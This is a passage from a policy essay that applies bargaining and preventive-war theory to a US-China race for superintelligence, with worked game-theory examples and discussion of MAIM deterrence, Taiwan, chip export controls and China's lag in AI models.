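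In Fearon's model, preventive war can occur even when neither government is greedy, both understand each other's motives perfectly, and they agree about the balance of power. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side can dictate terms, even if it doesn't expect an attack. An American promise never to invade China would therefore solve only part of the problem, since Chinese officials could still expect to give way on one dispute after another.

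Fearon's main example is Germany's fear of Russia's growing power in 1914, which Waltz also cited. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders might have liked to promise moderation, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but that misjudgements about what Russia and Britain would do also contributed to its outbreak.

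Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its size and speed. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival content with a series of concessions, but if it shifts quickly, nothing the rising state can give now makes up for what it will be able to take later. In one version of Powell's model, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both governments care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. The shift therefore has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and no shift is large enough if war would destroy half of it.

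Ordinary economic growth seldom produces shifts of this kind. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare, and China's own rise took decades. But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to cause a large and rapid shift. The faster and more decisive the breakthrough supporters predict, the more closely it resembles the case in which Powell's model predicts war.

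Powell also describes a slower route to war, in which a state may fight because paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A long AI arms race could lead to war in this way even if neither side came close to a breakthrough.

### A worked example

Suppose two states split a prize worth 1 equally in every period, and one of them, the leader, is about to make a breakthrough in AI. A war now would give its rival a 50% chance of winning the whole prize for good, but would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.2 per period. The rival's expected payoff from war is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rival values each period at 90% of the one before it, so an income of 1 per period for ever is worth 10, and war is worth 3.0.

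To keep the peace, the leader offers the rival the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. If the breakthrough proves decisive and the leader exploits it, the rival gets nothing in later periods. Otherwise the rival keeps its 0.5 per period, which is worth 4.5 in total from the next period onwards. If the rival assigns probability *q* to the breakthrough being both decisive and exploited, peace is worth 1 + 4.5(1 − *q*) to it. War is better for the rival only if *q* exceeds about 0.56.

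This belief combines a judgement about technology with one about the leader's intentions. A rival that gives each a 70% probability has a *q* of 0.49 and stays at peace, while one that gives each 80% has a *q* of 0.64 and attacks. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Value of war to the rival | War pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| The leader offers nothing extra today | 3.0 | 0.44 |
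| War costs 0.3 per period | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| War costs 0.6 per period | −1.0 | Never |
| The rival has only a 30% chance of winning | 1.0 | Never |
| War costs 0.6 per period, and subjugation is worth −1 per period instead of 0 | −6.0 | 0.85 |

If war brings a loss of 0.6, which might represent nuclear retaliation, fighting is worth less than nothing to the rival, and it would do better to surrender. This is the main reason to expect caution between the United States and China, and it applies even if the rival is certain that the breakthrough will be decisive.

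The last row shows how that reasoning could fail. The basic example values subjugation at zero, but rulers who expect to lose power may also expect prison or death. If subjugation counts as −1 per period, whether it follows a lost war or a bad peace, then a rival that is nearly certain peace would lead to subjugation does better by fighting even a very destructive war. Talk of whether the Chinese Communist Party will survive gives its leaders a reason to make that assumption.

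The row with a 30% chance of winning fits Fiammenghi's account of the dangerous middle stage. A rival's incentive to fight is greatest while the two sides are still fairly even, because a rival that has already fallen far behind has little to gain by fighting.

A rival would lose much less through sabotage than through war. Suppose sabotage brings it a one-time loss of 0.5, including the risk of retaliation, and has a 30% chance of preventing the breakthrough for good. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4.5*q*, which exceeds the loss once *q* passes 0.37. A rival would therefore turn to sabotage at a much lower level of alarm than would lead it to war.

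That calculation depends heavily on the attack stopping the leader for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account of preventive war doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, fighting solves it because the winner takes everything permanently. A raid on data centres would leave the leader's scientists and chip designers still at work, and angrier than before. If the raid delayed a decisive breakthrough by only one period, it would be worth at most 0.45 to the rival, a tenth of the value of permanent success. A rival that expects only short delays has to keep attacking or find another way to protect itself.

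### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument against racing, starting from two assumptions in the case for it. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which requires a very sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should not want to race.

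If the United States would find a Chinese superintelligence intolerable for these reasons, China must find an American one intolerable too. China's leaders would also know they had to act before the system was finished. Hoping to keep the war limited, they might target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

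They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a war. China's leaders might not grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race them. American officials might try to hide their progress, but the energy use, buildings and supply chains of so large a project would reveal it. Or China's leaders might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal American models, the lead will not last, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Concentrating the project behind tight security would also make it easier to destroy in one strike.

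Katzke and Futerman then model the choice as a game. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, but only this order fits their explanation.) They call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing, regardless of what the other did.

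With these payoffs, a state that thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if *p* is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with quite imperfect verification.

That figure is low largely because the payoffs make holding back while a rival races only 1 point worse than a race between both, although the argument assumes that falling behind would threaten a state's survival. If the payoff for being left behind is −10 instead of 0, a state needs to see at least a 58% chance that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and neither state has an incentive to hold back.

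One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples is less encouraging than the table. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. They accept that a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. Such a government would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The table also counts war and damage to democracy among the harms of racing, which explains part of the difference. But two plausible sets of numbers give thresholds of 11% and 90%, so the game alone cannot settle much.

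Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the less hopeful game, a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment. The two approaches therefore differ more about where states start than about the remedy.

The argument is probably weakest in treating beliefs as all or nothing. A government might race because it sees a 30% chance that superintelligence will be decisive, since much of the spending would pay for itself commercially, but it would need to be far more confident to attack a nuclear power. In the worked example, two states with a *q* of 0.3 could race for years without either wanting a war. The claim about awareness is also too simple. The United States might race before China's leaders took superintelligence seriously,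 because it expected that they eventually would.

Katzke and Futerman say that a general technological lead need not include a race to superintelligence, so a government that only wants to stay ahead can largely escape the trap. Aschenbrenner can't escape it, because he accepts both assumptions. To answer Katzke and Futerman, he has to show that the United States can deter or survive an attack, or that his offer of a deal would come early enough and be believable enough to prevent one.

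### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to interfere with a bid for dominance, but they think this could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with hacking or help from insiders, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Since each side can wreck the other's project, neither has much reason to make such a bid.

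Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat more predictable. States would tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection for others to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for superintelligence.

The idea is attractive from a realist view because it gives the weaker side a check that it can use before the breakthrough, and it doesn't depend on anyone's good character. *Against racing to AGI* adds that states would have an incentive to be cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect each state to slow the other down under mutual deterrence, whereas in a race each speeds up its own work.

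However, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when the threat has to work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear stand-off. A first strike with probability π of success makes sense only if the value of victory exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the initial cost of the attack and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a victory worth more than about 12, while an attacker with a 10% chance needs one worth more than 910. A state whose weapons can survive an attack can therefore wait.

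The same model assumes that the first state to control AGI would dominate the loser completely and have no second strike to fear. The doubts about a decisive advantage apply to that assumption too. But if the assumption is right, waiting is the worst thing a rival can do. The rival has to detect the project, decide that it is dangerous and stop it before it succeeds.

A rival's progress in AI is difficult to detect. An early-warning satellite can spot a missile launch, but a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are designing drugs or improving the next generation of AI. A better training method might leave no visible trace. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of the systems' abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting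 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide how much AI progress by a rival would justify an attack. AI improves through many small steps, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for an attack. The leading country could advance so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. If rivals set a low threshold to prevent this, they might attack a project that posed no threat.

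Mazarr also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM could reply that a rival would need to hit only the largest training sites or their power supply, and that even a small chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might make a government hesitate. This reply has some merit, but a leading country that feared such an attack would spread its computing over more sites.

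The best-known case of covert sabotage against a strategic programme suggests that sabotage does little more than delay its target. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A delay could be more useful in AI, where a few months might matter more, but the saboteur would still have to use that time to catch up or reach an agreement.

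Escalation is the most serious problem. Covert sabotage is the safest form of MAIM because neither government has to admit it happened. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. The leader would probably gain these defences just as it approached the breakthrough, so its rivals would lose their covert options when they were most frightened.

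MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened states might try than as a plan for stability. Some of its supporting measures, such as clearer warnings and limited inspections, could prevent a mistaken attack even if nobody relied on the threat of sabotage to stop superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making the United States more resilient to whatever a rival's AI can do, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country has less reason to attack the leader if it expects to survive coming second.

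### How likely is a preventive attack?

Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

In the most detailed assessment, a RAND working paper titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They reach a calmer conclusion, judging the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one.

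This second finding complicates the realist objection, because the leader might be the one that starts the war. A state without AGI has to guess about a technology nobody has used, and its opponent is still roughly its equal. Once a state has AGI, it knows what the technology can do and what it stands to lose, and it may be much stronger than its rivals. This fits the worry that a leader would come to treat every foreign laboratory as a threat, and it means the danger would remain even if the race ended without an attack.

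In August 2026 the American analyst Jacob Stokes publicly discussed such an attack in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He wrote that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme options, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had finished its system. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI hazards, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), reported that the recommendation was widely criticised as reckless. The proposal is one think tank's contingency planning, not American policy, but a Chinese official who read it would learn that some Americans also see preventive attack as a possible answer to losing the race.

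Data centres have already become targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. But attacking a company's buildings in the Gulf is far less dangerous than attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would risk sabotage or preventive war. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might fail to stop the other side's programme. Bombing data centres might do more damage, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

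The history of nuclear proliferation supports those who doubt that rivals' alarm would lead to preventive war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Given that the United States accepted Mao's China becoming a nuclear power, a government would need to be very frightened to attack an established nuclear power over AI.

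However, Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. They think a similar gamble would be especially likely if one side saw the other's leading AI systems undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. In the terms of the worked example, *q* would rise sharply, and officials who had dismissed the subject for years would have only weeks or months to decide whether to act.

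Their disbelief has therefore been a source of safety. A revised version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, ties the odds of an attack to what leaders believe about AGI's power. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that if people who work on AI policy explain to governments how powerful AI may become, they may make war more likely, but if they keep quiet, governments will be unprepared. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments view the technology, but the dilemma is real. It is worst for advocates of superiority, because Chinese officials can also read the essays they write to convince Washington that the winner will dominate the world.

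A RAND study summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty may strengthen the pressure to act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks. A cautious government might ask for better evidence, while a fearful one might decide that it would never have enough.

Secrecy makes misjudgement more likely. Fearon describes how Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their 1904 war because Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew more about both armies, and its chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50%. But Japanese leaders could not correct the Russian view, because the Russians would not have believed a bare claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

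A state with a secret AI capability would face the same difficulty. If it revealed how it could break into a rival's command network, the rival would fix the weakness. If it said nothing, the rival might enter a crisis overconfident. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides might expect to win. Such a war could begin even if neither side meant to prevent a breakthrough.

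### Taiwan

A crisis over Taiwan is the most likely way for rivalry over AI to turn into a war between the United States and China. The two governments already have a dispute there that could lead to fighting, and the island's chip factories give them more to fight over. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait leads to war. China would only have to be somewhat more willing to take risks in a conflict it already had, as Germany was in 1914, without deciding to start a war about AI.

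Taiwan fits another form of the commitment problem. Fearon and Powell both discuss territory that is itself a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. A state may refuse to concede even a little of such land because doing so would strengthen the other side for the next dispute. The Winter War began in 1939 after Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to demand more.

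The more important Taiwan's factories become to military power, the harder it is for the United States or China to compromise over the island. An arrangement that gave China more control over Taiwan's exports might look minor today but affect which country has the better AI in five years. Neither government could rely on the other to keep a promise, whether China promised not to use that control or the United States promised to stop using Taiwanese chips to pull ahead.

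If Chinese leaders wanted to slow American AI, they could blockade Taiwan instead of bombing data centres in Virginia. A blockade would cut off the supply of new chips without an attack on American soil, so they might hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They could be badly wrong, because American presidents have deliberately left open whether they would fight for Taiwan, and a blockade would bring the two navies very close together.

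A blockade would also work slowly, because it would mainly affect later generations of models, so it makes most sense as a response to a lead that is growing over several years. If China's leaders believed an intelligence explosion had already begun, cutting off next year's chips would come too late, and they would have to consider attacking the data centres directly. The leading state's homeland is therefore more exposed in a sudden race than in a gradual one, where conflict is more likely to start over Taiwan.

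American export controls weaken one of the reasons for peace in the Taiwan Strait, an effect their supporters seldom discuss. A country that buys its best chips from Taiwan has a strong reason to keep the factories there running. If controls already deny China those chips, China loses less when the factories stop, while the United States loses as much as before. The controls may still be worth having because they slow China's progress. Making advanced chips in the United States, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, could also lead Beijing to conclude that Washington cared less about defending Taiwan.

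China has other reasons to hesitate before attacking Taiwan. A war would probably wreck the island's chip factories or cut them off from the foreign machines, chemicals and engineers they need, so China could not count on capturing a working chip industry. It would also disrupt the trade that much of China's economy depends on. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI race, so any attack would have several causes.

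China's military timetable adds to the worry. *Wartime Footing* (Jones, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping and the Communist Party have ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan successfully by 2027. China may therefore have the option to invade within about a year, during the same period in which Anthropic wants the United States to lock in its lead. The order does not mean that China has decided to invade.

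## How have China and other states reacted so far?

No government has yet attacked another to stop an AI breakthrough, so the evidence about rivals' alarm comes from what they have built, bought, withheld and said. Waltz predicted that states would balance against American power but could not say when, so a lack of balancing so far would not refute him. Signs of balancing would support him only if states are responding to American power, which is hard to establish because they also have commercial reasons to pursue AI.

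A better Chinese model narrows the American lead equally whether a company trained it to win customers or the government paid for it out of fear. A measure is more likely to be balancing than ordinary competition if the state accepts sacrifices that no expected profit or growth would justify, and if the measure began or grew sharply in response to the American lead.

In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer. Chinese officials then urged companies not to buy it, although many were short of chips. A government that expects Washington to cut off supply again has good reason to turn down a better chip and build up its own suppliers. But governments also protect young industries for purely economic reasons, so even here the motive is not completely clear.

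An American ally that supports a national AI company is pursuing normal industrial policy. Several allies would be balancing against the United States if they pooled their chips and research so that Washington could no longer dictate terms to them.

### China's measures before and after the 2022 controls

In October 2022, the United States introduced its first sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The table separates China's main measures before that date from those after it.

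| Area | Before October 2022 | Since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry | National investment fund (2014), Made in China 2025 plan (2015), second fund (2019) | Third fund (2024), about as large as the first two together |
| AI industry | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 (2017) | "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy (2025) |
| Military AI | Xi Jinping's call for "intelligentised" forces (2017) | Purchases of DeepSeek models for military use |
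| Mineral exports | Reported halt in rare-earth shipments to Japan (2010) | Curbs on gallium and germanium (2023) and on rare earths (2025) |
| Open-weight models | Few releases | Frequent releases of leading models |
| Distillation of American models | Little evidence | Documented cases from 2024 |

Anthropic correctly points out that the chip fund and Made in China 2025 came years before the controls. However, American pressure on Chinese technology also predates the 2022 controls. Washington refused to let Intel supply several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018, and began restricting Huawei in 2019. The first chip fund is older than all of these, so Beijing wanted to depend less on American chips before anyone in Washington had proposed a strategy of AI superiority.

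A realist can accept this, since Waltz expected other states to balance against American power in general. It is harder to reconcile with the narrower claim that the pursuit of AI superiority provoked China's effort. At most, that pursuit has intensified an effort already under way.

The same is true of military AI, which is the clearest form of balancing because armies don't adopt AI to make money. According to Anthropic, strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) see "intelligentization" as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. The PLA has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Paul Triolo, who has written with Graylin on the AI race, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little or no connection to the military.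 Both accounts could be right, because an army can run a published model without its developer's help.

The mineral curbs are much more clearly a reaction. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published new controls on chip-making machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls again. The rare-earth curbs of April 2025 had a different trigger, since they came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

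In October 2025 Beijing went further and required case-by-case approval for rare earths destined for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, it suspended these rules for a year. Such curbs reduce Chinese exporters' sales and encourage foreign customers to find other suppliers, so commercial motives do not easily explain them. They make attempts to weaken China more damaging to the United States, though they do not make China stronger in AI. Waltz thought a leading state needed this kind of outside check.

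Commercial interest is a simpler explanation for open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American companies that keep theirs private. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves. That choice makes more sense if the labs want to earn more from their work than if they had been publishing models to weaken the United States.

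Distillation is harder to classify. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the practice and published its findings in November (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

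Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. Doing so saves money, so companies need no strategic motive for it, even though it narrows the American lead. It would also be a fragile way to balance against the United States. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

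### Do export controls spur self-reliance?

Critics of the export controls say they have pushed China to build the industry Washington wanted to prevent. Triolo points to Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and to the strong models DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the restrictions. He also puts the cost of disruption to American, European and Asian chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, money that could have paid for research.

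Chinese chipmakers have gained share in their home market. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026, covering China's market for data-centre AI chips. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that domestic suppliers together have passed half the market. But Washington had partly closed this market to Nvidia, so the Chinese share would have risen even if Chinese factories had not increased production. And as Li's title indicates, developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training the most advanced models.

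Defenders of the controls look at total output. Anthropic's figure that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 matches an estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That estimate is deliberately generous to Huawei, assuming 800,000 chips in 2025 (twice the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei can add production.

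Chris McGuire, who worked on this question at the National Security Council until 2024, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the best American chip is about four times as powerful as the best Chinese one. People who worked on a policy have some stake in its success, but other analysts also find a large American lead. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

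Researchers at Epoch AI trace Huawei's shortfall against Nvidia mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

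The two sides are partly arguing about different things, China's effort and its output. The export controls have probably increased the effort, because Chinese chipmakers now have customers who once bought from Nvidia and a government willing to spend far more on them. The controls have also reduced the output, because the same chipmakers cannot buy the best equipment or enough memory. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, said access to American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency.

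Output matters most in deciding whether to keep the controls, and on current figures their defenders have the better case until about 2030. But Waltz's prediction is about effort, so a state that spends heavily to offset a stronger one is balancing even if it falls further behind.

### How far behind is China?

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led by then with 368.

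This kind of lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and the extra 29 days are the time since then. Lags at release are therefore better for judging a trend. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, so the leading Chinese models seem to be getting closer, although three releases are a small sample.

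The figure also leaves out every unpublished model. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could make the true American lead longer. Some Chinese labs have begun to hold back their best work, which could make it shorter. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as the leading Chinese model. Some of the gap between Chinese open models and American closed ones therefore reflects which companies choose to publish rather than which country has better researchers.

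Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a model trained on another model's answers may copy its results better than its underlying ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The lag on Epoch AI's index has averaged four months since January 2026.

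In cybersecurity, where the military consequences are most direct, Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests that the gap has narrowed, although its two ranges overlap.

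A lagging model can still be dangerous. In one test from the research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A rival without the world's best model can still threaten serious damage in return if its model can find weaknesses its opponent has not yet repaired.

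China can build models only a few months behind American ones, although its leading chip designer produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The 4% compares the two companies' yearly output, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, the output of other Chinese designers, and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. By Segal's figures for installed computing power in 2025, the American advantage was about five to one.

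Chinese companies also use American chips they do not own. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law did not prevent this because it covered chip sales, not remote access. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

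Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as much. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. American labs have a commercial interest in the official's view because it makes their competitors' success look like theft.

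Model scores and chip counts also measure different kinds of power. A score measures how well one copy of a model performs, while the number of chips limits how many copies a country can run at once. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decisive lead depends on billions of automated scientists working together. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times the computing power, that country could assign ten times as many copies to weapons research. China could therefore be three months behind on the scores of public models and still fall much further behind in what it could do with AI.

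For now, the US lead over China in AI models is far shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in, and the United States does not have unbalanced power in AI. The chip gap gives Beijing more reason to worry about the future because it is widening.

### How Beijing reads American aims

Chinese officials mostly describe American policy as an attempt to hold back their country's development. In March 2023 Xi told delegates at an annual political meeting that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. His officials used similar terms on 17 November 2026, a day after the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might end up serving China.

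China's foreign ministry spokesperson called US chip export restrictions economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the party-owned Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry accused the United States of seeking a decisive military advantage, but officials write such statements for the public, so they are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe.

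Some Chinese experts seem to see a military threat. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing certainly know the American argument that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications as of 2025. If he is right, the alarm that Katzke and Futerman expect has hardly begun.

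Rendall and colleagues similarly do not think China is talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

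Anthropic disagrees about China's ambitions, citing Beijing's investment of tens of billions of dollars in chips and AI. The two positions can be reconciled, because China can pursue its stated goals without a crash programme for superintelligence. It aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI+" programme concentrates on putting AI into factories, services and government. The lack of public evidence for a crash programme doesn't rule out a secret one, but China's shortage of chips would make a very large one difficult to run. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing.

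Chinese leaders have also been willing to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule, Xi called for the two countries to guard together against the security risks of AI and to keep it under human control. He also told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The meeting was warm, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

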